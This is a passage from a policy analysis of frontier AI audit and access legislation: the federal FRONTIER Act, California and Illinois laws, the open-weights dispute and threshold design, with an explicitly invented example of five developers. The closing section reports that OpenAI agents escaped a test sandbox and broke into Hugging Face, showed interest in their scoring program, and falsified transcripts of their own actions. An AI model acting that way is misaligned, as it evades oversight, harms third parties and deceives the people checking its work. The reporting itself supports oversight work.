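A bill in Congress, H.R. 9925, goes further. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft as broad, also covering workforce training, AI literacy and international standards. The sponsors then developed its rules on frontier models into the separate bill. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce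 Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, they introduced it on 23 July with four other members from both parties.

The *FRONTIER Act*, as introduced in the US House of Representatives (2026), would require large developers to undergo an annual outside compliance audit, and very large ones to also undergo continuing assessment by a licensed outside body. The bill separates the two groups by revenue and spending on AI.

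The compliance audit, like the one in Illinois, assesses whether the developer has followed its own published framework. The developer must give the auditor timely access to the materials, records, personnel and systems reasonably necessary for the task. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

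The bill is unclear about who may read this audit in full. One clause lets the US Attorney General and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create, see the report on request, but only with redactions. Another requires a developer that redacts what it publishes to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The Under Secretary would therefore probably get the full audit, while the Attorney General would get only a redacted version.

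The continuing assessment is the more ambitious part. An independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, judges whether a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. A developer that faithfully follows a weak framework would pass a compliance audit but could fail this assessment. The assessment covers models the developer uses internally as well as those it releases.

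A verifier may ask for unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for its assessments and "ongoing monitoring". The developer may impose confidentiality and security rules, but they must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If the developer materially limits access, the verifier must describe the limit in its report. A developer that refuses access risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General can ask a court to order compliance.

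The verifier decides how often to report, but must do so at least once every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate the wording before the government sees it. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier has another seven days to say whether that is enough. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must file another report within a week. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

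The public sees only a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which the developer publishes on its website within 30 days of receiving the report, with an explanation of the redactions. The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can challenge a redaction as too broad, and the Under Secretary must rule on the challenge within 30 days. The verifier cannot bring such a challenge and has no right to publish the report. The bill also exempts the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, so no one can use that law to obtain them from the Commerce Department.

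The bill also gives verifiers reasons to be strict. The Under Secretary must revoke an organisation's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the organisation shows that it identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Licensed verifiers are immune from lawsuits over catastrophes that the models cause, except for wilful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury. Without this immunity, few organisations might accept the work, but it also removes one of the usual penalties for carelessness.

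The access clause has no quick procedure for deciding what is "reasonably necessary", whereas a regulator applying Article 40 must rule on a platform's objection within 15 days. The clause also lists categories of access but does not define how much access each one includes. Access to "systems" could mean that the verifier may run an unreleased model with its safeguards off, or that it may watch an employee do so.

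The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes this as the only way federal officials could restrict a model on that ground. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

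#### State laws and the bill's prospects

A federal right of access could preempt, or displace, stronger state rights. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Its definition of auditing expressly includes any requirement to provide access to a model, its weights, training data, source code or test results. Under the July text, a state therefore could not go beyond the federal rules and give reviewers of catastrophic risk the same level of access as an employee. The effect on the Illinois audit is less clear, because the clause stops states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, but applies only to "new" obligations.

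The sponsors are revising this part. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan released an outline on 19 November that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. By 29 November she had not released the full text. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". This could be hard to judge for access laws, because one state might give auditors more documents while another lets them publish more freely, and it is not obvious how to compare either with the federal rule.

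*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a 1 December discussion of the bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, criticised a three-year bar on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The June discussion draft had a three-year clause, but the bill introduced in July has no time limit, so it is unclear which text he meant. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, wanted one national standard. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

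The House referred H.R. 9925 to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), but had not passed it by late November. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November but have not settled how to handle AI, and that states may move faster than Congress. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

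### California regulates the auditors

In 2026 California passed two laws about the reviewers themselves, State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405. In June the two legislators announced that they were amending their bills to work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). Newsom has since signed both. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, SB 813 sets standards for independent verification organisations and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators.

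By that description, the two laws determine who can credibly call themselves an independent evaluator, but they do not oblige a developer to admit one. They are still useful groundwork, because a law that entitled "an independent auditor" to enter a company would need some way to exclude both Curran's neighbour and a consultancy that the developer had set up to do the audit.

Newsom has asked a group of experts to recommend whether California should add a requirement for evaluators embedded in the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether it should define an adequate audit. Their report was due in November 2026. No published report is known, and it is unclear whether the group met the deadline.

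The group will also have to deal with evaluators' dependence on the companies that hire them. Some evaluators have told Bauer-Kahan that they "have to be careful" because they want to be invited back. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund that would pay the evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Keith says Utah legislators are also considering whether to make audits mandatory and how to manage conflicts of interest when a company selects and pays its own auditor.

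### Can a developer comply on paper?

One criticism of these audit laws is that a developer could satisfy them with paperwork. The developer writes the framework, chooses and pays the auditor, and makes the first decision about what is "reasonably necessary" for the auditor to see.

A company and its auditor could both obey the law even if the auditor checked only that a committee had met. Suppose the company promises in its framework that a committee will consider the safety tests before each release. The auditor asks for evidence, receives minutes showing that the committee met every time, and reports substantial compliance. The company publishes the report with a few redactions. The auditor has not read the transcripts of the tests that went badly, spoken to the engineers who ran them or tried the model. The framework may never have defined what result would delay a release.

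Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that an organisation is more likely to do the minimum when it commissions an assessment only to meet a legal requirement, and that assessors then find it harder to win the cooperation they need to change anything important. Bauer-Kahan also worries about performative testing but thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it. They may be talking about different laws, since a specific duty requires more of an organisation doing the minimum than a vague one does. O'Shaughnessy's point about cooperation would apply to either.

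Defenders of a general access clause reply that legislators should leave the details to later rules. Testing methods change quickly, and a list of required access written in 2026 might soon be obsolete. Goyal and colleagues found in experiments that deeper access helped with some tasks and not others, which is a reason not to fix one level of access for every audit. Schruers argues that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure and against which standards, and suggests drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The FRONTIER Act leaves the minimum requirements for its licensed verifiers' assessments to the Under Secretary, who must set them within 180 days of enactment. Each verifier must submit its methods for approval before it gets a licence.

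The reply is convincing where a law names someone to write the rules and sets a deadline, as the FRONTIER Act does for the verifiers. It is less convincing for the bill's annual compliance audit. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which would make a very thin framework unlawful, but is not specifically instructed to define what the compliance auditor may see. In Illinois, the auditor has to rely on generally accepted standards and best practices, which are still being developed for frontier AI. An administration that disliked the law could also set the requirements low or miss the deadline.

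A legislature could write into the statute the kinds of access that are unlikely to become obsolete, such as interviews with staff, raw test results and use of unreleased models. It could also name someone to settle disputes quickly, and leave a regulator to keep the technical methods up to date. The verifier clause in the FRONTIER Act already covers staff and systems by name, so it would mainly need to specify the level of access and a procedure for disputes.

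### The provisions compared

No statute or bill in the table below gives reviewers a right to publish their findings. The only protection for publication is the promise that signatories make under the EU's voluntary Code. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no audit duty, access right, protection for publication or power to stop a model, and published accounts of SB 813 and AB 1405 mention none of these. The Illinois measure also contains no power to stop a model.

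| Law and status in early December 2026 | Audit required | Depth of access stated | Publication by the reviewer protected | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Yes, yearly from 2026 | Unredacted materials, as necessary | Empty | No release at unreasonable risk; the attorney general could sue |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
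| New York RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| EU AI Act (in force) and Code of Practice (voluntary) | No audit in the act; signatories of the Code agree to outside evaluation, with exceptions | For the Commission and its experts: API, other technical means, source code. For evaluators under the Code: "appropriate" | Only by signatories' promise not to sue, with conditions | Yes, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall |
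| Illinois SB 315 (enacted; audits from 2028) | Yes, yearly | Reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted ones | Empty | Empty |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (bill, not passed) | Yes, yearly; very large developers also need continuing assessment | Reasonably necessary records, staff and systems; no level set | Empty; the developer publishes a redacted copy | Yes, by emergency order |
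| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed 2026) | None reported; they cover standards and a registry for evaluators | None reported | None reported | None reported |

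## July to September 2026: the dispute over open weights, and whom the duty should bind

On Friday 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight models. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although both mostly offer closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, but Anthropic had not.

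The dispute that followed was about which developers an AI law should bind and what should trigger its duties. Anyone drafting an access law has to answer the same questions, although the signatories did not discuss a right of access for reviewers.

### The letter, the reply and the September complaint

The letter came while the US government was deciding how to respond to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that rivalled the products of Anthropic and OpenAI. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of improperly using American models to build Kimi K3. The alleged method was distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions, and technology companies feared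 a wider crackdown on open weights.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on Microsoft's website, argued that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. Its signatories conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that closed models are not safe by default either, because they can be breached, misused or "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". This last argument is a good reason to let outsiders inspect closed developers. The signatories did not ask for such inspections, perhaps because several of them would have been inspected themselves. They asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared data and evaluation tools, and no premature restrictions on open models.

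Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post Anthropic published. He opposed a ban on open weights and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted to require safety tests before release for every "sufficiently capable" model, open or closed, and to exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. He doubted that broad access to powerful models helps defenders more than attackers, and thought testing should settle the question.

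Critics were not reassured. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already described closer scrutiny of open weights as regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)). Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, wrote that Anthropic just wanted to ban everything that makes such models good. Amodei's July post does not go that far, but in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had said that the government should be able to block a model that outside testing showed to be too dangerous. For an open-weight model, that could mean the weights are never released.

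The complaint returned after *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed on 12 September that "each frontier AI company" give embedded evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to this and called on governments to require it of the other frontier companies. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, objected that almost everything in the plan is easy for a closed laboratory and impossible for an open one. The owner of a closed model controls every copy, so an assessor can certify how the model behaves. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the certificate no longer describes the copies in use. Xataka credits this argument to an analysis in VentureBeat, which compared the plan with California's vetoed SB 1047. Xataka adds that Amodei's essay never mentions open weights, and that the companies now setting the limits have the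 most to lose from cheap open models.

The objection holds against the checkpoints in the plan as Xataka describes it, where a sufficiently capable model would need a certificate that it behaves as intended, because no developer can vouch for copies that strangers have altered. The objection does not hold against embedded evaluators, who would study a company's staff, records and training methods, because an open developer has all of these. Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models, could give an evaluator a desk and a login as easily as Anthropic could. Mistral might find a permanent review team harder to afford, but that is a reason to consider a company's size rather than whether it publishes weights.

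### Two faults in a release-based trigger

Critics of a release-based trigger say that it burdens developers who publish their weights. As SB 1047's opponents pointed out, a developer cannot control copies of its weights that others have downloaded. If release triggers a duty to monitor the model or shut it down, a developer that releases its weights takes on a duty it can no longer perform. It can avoid this problem by keeping the model closed, but outsiders then have less to inspect.

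The trigger also misses powerful models that a company uses only internally. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by a British law firm, reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal test of their hacking ability, and that OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem. The harm did not depend on offering a model to customers. Amodei wrote in July that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese military. An American access law could cover an American company's unreleased models, though not a Chinese military one.

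These faults are less common in enacted law than the dispute suggests. California's SB 53 covers a developer once it starts training a large enough model, even if it never releases the model. Release triggers only some of the duties, mainly the transparency report, and publishing weights counts as release just as selling access does. The criticism applies more to the EU's AI Act, because most of its duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market, and lawyers disagree about whether purely internal use counts.

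A rule about release does not always put open developers at a disadvantage. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models. His example is Meta, which released Muse Spark 1.1 as a closed model and planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. In cybersecurity testing, version 1.1 had reached the internet and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy sees no reason to test version 1.2 less because Meta intends to publish its weights.

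### The thresholds in existing laws and bills

In most of the laws discussed so far, a measure of size determines whom the law binds. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros.

| Law or bill | Threshold | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs; for a modified version of such a model, at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million | No exemption, but the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control |
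| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; the heavier duties also require annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates | No exemption |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | No exemption |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual revenue above $500 million for the audit duty | None reported |
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ operations, the act presumes systemic risk; the Commission can also designate models below the line | Open-source models escape some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk |
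| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) | Revenue and spending on AI, with a higher tier for continuing assessment | None reported |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | None; the act counts users of a service |

#### Training compute

Compute is a rough guide to how capable a model may be, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. A common method is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens would need about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly below the American threshold. Another two trillion tokens would put it above the threshold. SB 53 counts later rounds of training towards the total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work into stages.

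Distillation is a better way around the threshold. Amodei wrote in July that it takes much less compute than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models within a few months of the best American ones. A distilled model could fall below 10²⁶ operations even though its abilities came from a model well above that threshold. A drafter could also count the compute used to train the original model, but this would be difficult if a different company trained it and did not agree to the copying.

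A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. When SB 1047 was before the legislature, one group of critics observed that no model had yet reached 10²⁶ operations and warned that the bill could freeze open-source development at its 2024 level (Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024)). As companies buy more chips, more of them cross the threshold. Better training methods have the opposite effect, since they let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 could be matched with a quarter of that in 2028, and the law would not cover the newer model.

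#### Revenue

Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, and accountants already audit it. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates because a company might otherwise move its AI work to a subsidiary with few sales. A laboratory funded by investors is a harder case, because it could train one of the world's most capable models, sell nothing and stay below the $500 million threshold indefinitely. Because SB 53 uses the previous year's revenue, it can also be slow to cover a company that grows quickly.

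#### Spending

A spending threshold would cover such a laboratory, but accounting choices affect the total. A developer may rent chips, buy them or receive them from a partner in exchange for shares, and only renting produces a simple annual bill. SB 1047 dealt with this by pricing the compute at average market rates.

A spending threshold also exempts larger training runs as computing prices fall. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Training with just over 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, which is above SB 1047's $100 million threshold. If the hourly price halved, the same run would cost about $69 million. SB 1047 would then no longer have covered the model, because it required a model to exceed both the spending threshold and the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

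According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Scott Wiener cited SB 1047's lower figure of $10 million for modified models as evidence that he had listened to open-source developers.

#### Users and capability

A threshold based on user numbers, as in the Digital Services Act, misses a model that only employees use. A capability threshold comes closest to what most people worry about. Mishcon de Reya considers a capability threshold with an exemption for smaller developers "the right structure", although it does not want AI companies to set the threshold alone. But somebody must test a model to learn whether the law requires testing it. If the developer runs that first test, it can use a weak method and report a low score. A capability threshold therefore needs either an outside tester or a simpler measure, such as compute, to decide which models get the first test.

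#### Who may change the numbers

A legislature could let a regulator update the thresholds, but that power also causes suspicion. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, says that full licensing under the FRONTIER Act applies only above very large revenue and spending thresholds. He also describes an early critic who agreed that the bill would not kill open source but condemned it because the regulator could move the thresholds. thezvi finds this unreasonable, since a bill cannot both guarantee that anyone may publish any model and deal with catastrophic risk. Still, a drafter could meet part of the concern with little downside by letting the regulator raise the thresholds on its own but requiring a legislative vote to lower them.

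### A test of scale, then a test of opacity

None of the laws in the table bases the amount of inspection a developer must accept on what outsiders can already see. The EU comes closest, because it excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, but not for the models it considers most dangerous. Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, proposes a legal duty to open the weights of any model a company offers to the public, while internal and research models may stay closed. A right of access would instead let a company keep its public models closed if it admitted reviewers.

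The illustrative procedure below combines a test of scale with a test of opacity. Some of its figures come from existing laws, and the rest are invented.

1. **Measure the developer.** The law covers a developer that, counting its affiliates, meets at least two of three conditions. It has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model in the past two years, or has begun a training run of that size. It has spent more than $500 million in the past year on developing general-purpose models, including the market value of computing power supplied by partners. It has had more than $500 million in revenue in the past year.
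2. **List the models.** A covered developer gives the regulator a confidential list of every general-purpose model it has in training, internal use or service.
3. **Ask what outsiders can inspect.** For each model and each type of company record, the regulator asks whether a competent outsider could examine it today without the developer's permission.
4. **Open the rest.** Reviewers may inspect whatever outsiders cannot.

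A duty that applies to any company meeting two of three conditions, on compute, spending and revenue, is harder to avoid than one that depends on a single condition. An investor-funded laboratory with no sales would still meet the conditions for compute and spending. A company that relied on distillation might stay below the compute threshold but would qualify once its spending and revenue were high enough. A bank that buys AI services would not qualify however large it was, because it neither trains large models nor spends heavily on developing them, though its revenue would bring it under the law if one condition were enough. Requiring all three conditions would let a developer avoid the duty by staying below any one of them.

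The opacity test applies to particular models and records, so publishing weights removes only part of the duty. Reviewers would keep access to everything the weights do not reveal, including the next model in training.

The law would also need to define when weights count as open. The weights should be those of the version customers use, and the licence should allow outsiders to test the model and publish their results. A reviewer may be able to download a very large model but not afford the hardware to run it, so the law could count such a model as open only if the developer or a public body gives reviewers enough computing power. A developer's hosted version, with its own filters and instructions, would need a separate assessment.

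Mishcon de Reya argues that a capability threshold is easier to justify in law than any rule "keyed to openness". It says regulators generally care about foreseeable risk and the likelihood of harm, not licensing models. This is a fair criticism of a law that exempts every open-weight developer or targets all of them. It applies less to the procedure above, which assigns duties by size and uses openness only to remove inspections that would duplicate what anyone can already do. But a court might still ask why a developer's choice to publish its weights should affect its legal duties at all, and the answer would have to be that the duty exists to give outsiders access they would otherwise lack.

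### Five invented developers

The five companies below are invented. They show how the result changes with the trigger.

| Developer | Largest training run | Yearly spending on AI development | Yearly revenue | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large closed | 4 × 10²⁶ | $9 billion | $12 billion | No weights; three models in service and one in training |
| Large open | 2 × 10²⁶ | $3 billion | $900 million | Weights of its three models in service; one more in training |
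| Small open | 2 × 10²⁵ | $60 million | $15 million | Weights of its only model |
| Small closed | 2 × 10²⁵ | $70 million | $40 million | No weights; one model in service |
| Mixed | 3 × 10²⁶ | $2 billion | $200 million | Weights of two old, small models; its best model is internal only |

In this example, the release-based trigger applies when a company publishes or sells access to a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is the EU's, but the example uses none of the EU's other rules. The mixed company's two published models each took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The scale trigger uses the two-out-of-three rule, and the last column adds the opacity test.

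| Developer | Release-based trigger | Scale trigger | Scale and opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large closed | Covered for the three models in service | Covered in full | Covered in full |
| Large open | Covered for the three published models | Covered in full | Covered, except for what outsiders can learn from the three published models |
| Small open | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Small closed | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
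| Mixed | Not covered | Covered in full | Covered, except for what outsiders can learn from the two old models |

The release-based trigger gives the strangest result, because a company with $15 million in revenue has to admit reviewers while the mixed company, which spends $2 billion a year on a better model that nobody outside can see, does not. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ operations would exempt the two small companies but still would not cover the mixed one. Under SB 53's test, the mixed company's compute would make it a frontier developer, but its $200 million in revenue would exempt it from the heavier duties. The two-out-of-three rule covers it because it meets the compute and spending criteria.

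The opacity test reduces what some companies must open to reviewers, but the law still covers the same companies. The reduction can be roughly measured by counting items on the earlier list of things a reviewer might inspect. That list has four items for each model (outputs, weights, training records and safety tests) and five for the company as a whole (monitoring, internal use, incidents, decisions and staff). The large closed company has four models, so it has 21 items, and reviewers may see them all. Its customers can put questions to three of the models, but only while the company lets them keep their accounts. The large open company also has 21 items, but publishing three models removes the outputs and weights of each, which leaves 15.

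The mixed company has 17 items, and its two old models remove four, leaving 13. By this count it appears nearly as open as the large open company, although it hides the one model that matters most. A law should therefore set exemptions separately for each model, rather than exempt every developer whose openness score is above a certain mark.

In this example at least, the scale test accounts for most of the exclusions and the opacity test removes little, so a drafter might reasonably leave the opacity test out. Reviewers will not waste time demanding private access to weights they can download, and a law without the test would avoid arguments over what counts as open. The case for keeping it is that developers get some benefit from publishing their weights and courts can see the purpose of the duty.

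Both small companies in the example are exempt, even though one of them might train an unusually dangerous model with little compute. The law could let a regulator extend the duty to a smaller developer after an outside test shows that its model is nearly as capable as the best ones. Small developers would then lose some of the certainty that a fixed threshold gives them.

### Risks that nobody can recall

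Some people object to any relief for open weights, because a developer cannot take back a dangerous model after publishing it. Amodei makes this point, and the July signatories accept that publication cannot be reversed. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models with the safeguards deliberately removed, and that making one takes little expertise or money. On this view, the large open company in the example needs more supervision than the closed one.

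That may be right about safety testing, but it does not follow that the company needs less relief from inspection. The relief applies only to things that outsiders can already examine, and it does not certify the model as safe or excuse the developer from any separate duty to test it. While a model is still in training, its weights are private, so reviewers have full access to it and could warn the public before the company publishes anything. They could not stop the release, though, because a right of access leaves that decision with the developer. Keeping some weights from ever becoming public would require an approval gate as well.

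How urgent that is depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the gap at about six months and argues that if closed models were aligned (reliably acting as people intend) but open ones were dangerous, the closed models would have that long to warn people and prepare. Xataka puts it at three to six months. This may not be enough, because, as Amodei fears in his reply to the letter, a capable model could quickly help someone weaponise a virus, while defences would take years to build. Six months might be enough to fix software but would be very short for developing a vaccine. The gap could also shrink if Kimi K3 is as close to the leading American models as the press reports suggest.

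MacCarthy would apply the same safety tests to open and closed models. He rejects the argument that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards, answering that people can also remove them from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. His comparison slightly overstates the similarity, since the owner of a closed model can detect and stop some of these attempts. But it supports treating safety tests and access for reviewers as separate questions, so that neither open nor closed developers avoid both.

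### Opening one part to close the rest

Developers might also use partial openness to avoid the duty. A company could publish an old model, call itself open and ask for an exemption. It could publish weights from an early stage of training and sell a much-changed version, or publish the weights of the model it sells under a licence that forbids safety research.

If relief applies to one model and one type of information at a time, companies gain little from most of these moves. The mixed company would gain almost nothing by publishing a third old model, because reviewers would still see everything about its best one. Without the confidential list of models, a regulator might not know that the internal model exists. Leaving that model off the list would be a clear violation rather than just a generous reading of "open".

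Gold's proposal is more exposed to this problem, although he writes that there is "nothing in it to game or dodge". A company could keep its best model internal, use it for research or to build other products, and release a weaker one to the public with open weights. It might also offer the best model only to selected businesses and argue that they are not "the public". Gold says governments could still get access to unreleased models, but his rule gives independent reviewers no such access. If publishing a model meant giving it to competitors for free, more companies would probably make the same choice as the mixed company.

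Some cases would still be disputed. If a developer keeps training a published model, somebody has to decide when the result becomes a different model. A drafter could set a threshold, such as additional training that uses 1% of the original compute, but a small amount of further training can change behaviour considerably. It would be safer to treat any version with different weights as a separate model until the developer publishes those weights too.

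### Secrecy as protection against theft

A closed developer may answer that it has good reason to be closed, because criminals and foreign governments want its weights and details of its safeguards would help people defeat them. In his June essay, Amodei called for strong security standards to protect the weights of advanced models and for regular attempts to break those defences. If Congress required such protection, it would be odd to fault developers for the resulting secrecy.

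The opacity test requires the developer to let reviewers in under security rules, but does not require it to publish the weights. Amodei supports both strong protection and embedded evaluators, so he evidently considers them compatible. Reviewers can test a model inside the company's systems without being able to copy the weights, as Casper and colleagues proposed for deeper audits.

Some risk remains, because each reviewer is another person whom a thief could bribe or whose account a hacker could steal. If 1,000 employees already have comparable access, five reviewers increase the number by only 0.5%, but attackers might single them out, especially if the same five people worked at several companies. The law could require reviewers to use the developer's equipment and pass the same background checks as its staff. It should also avoid rewarding developers for publishing details that would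 help attackers, by giving no relief for such disclosures.

Mishcon de Reya doubts that closed weights offer much long-term protection. It argues that states and well-funded attackers eventually get what they want, but it cites history only in general terms and gives no figures, so this is more a judgement than a finding. It also notes that closed weights did not prevent the July attack on Hugging Face, which came from models their own developer was testing. Secrecy can protect a model from outsiders, but it doesn't stop the model from harming them, and it makes the danger harder for them to notice.

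### Whether the costs protect the largest companies

Critics objected most often that large companies can afford regulation that their competitors cannot. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports Sacks's claim that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily comply with, eliminating start-ups and open-source rivals. Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's position defensible in principle, but also says that a rich laboratory can absorb the costs more easily than a small open-source team.

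Gold explains more fully how this would happen. Legislators need technical help, and the people who understand the details work for the leading laboratories, so these laboratories help write the law. Each incident then adds a rule, and nobody removes the old ones. The largest companies hire lawyers to help them comply, while each new requirement makes it harder for smaller companies to catch up with them. He expects this to happen with both embedded evaluators and compute thresholds.

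An exemption for small developers answers part of the objection. Suppose a permanent team of reviewers costs $10 million a year at any company. That is less than 0.1% of the large closed company's revenue, about 1.1% of the large open company's, and two thirds of the small open company's. Under the scale test, the companies that critics accuse of seeking protection still pay this cost, while their smallest competitors are exempt.

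The exemption does not help a company that has just crossed the threshold, which may be the market leaders' most serious competitor. At $500 million in revenue, the same team costs 2% of revenue, more than twenty times the large closed company's share. Mistral, according to Xataka, has just raised €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion. A threshold based on revenue alone could leave out a challenger like this for years, whereas the spending condition that stops a secretive laboratory from escaping could cover it as soon as it started to use the money.

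A drafter could reduce this cost by charging covered developers in proportion to their spending on AI and paying the reviewers from a common fund, as Caroline Siegel-Singh has proposed for evaluators in California. A charge of 0.2% would take $18 million from the large closed company, $6 million from the large open one and $4 million from the mixed one. The $28 million total would nearly pay for three teams at $10 million each. A company that had just crossed the threshold, with $500 million in spending, would pay $1 million. The fund would not cover the time a company's engineers spend answering questions, which is probably a greater burden for a small staff.

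The charge would leave Gold's argument about who writes the rules unanswered. Anthropic has already committed to embedded evaluators, so a law requiring other companies to do the same would raise their costs more than Anthropic's. Amodei may be sincere and still benefit from such a law. This is a reason for legislators to take technical advice from people outside the leading developers, and to set an expiry date on detailed rules so that someone has to justify renewing them. It is a weaker reason to have no access law, because the same companies already decide who may inspect them and on what terms.

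## July to September 2026: agent incidents, and the call for employee-level access

An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a command line. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got out of their sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, examine what the agents had done.

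### METR at OpenAI and Anthropic

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at GovAI, a research organisation. OpenAI agreed to the extra visits so that the investigators could clear up questions and fix weaknesses in earlier drafts of their report. Their material included about 1,300 transcripts of what agents read, wrote and did, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. The investigators could not read all of this in the time, so they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which cost about $400,000 in API credits.

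They found that one of the agents' main motives was to understand the program that scored their work. They also found that agents had learned to falsify records of their own actions, so the commands in a transcript no longer matched what the agent had done. These techniques affected about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. Another 10% or so of the agents' activity was missing because runs had ended early or the machines had been reset.

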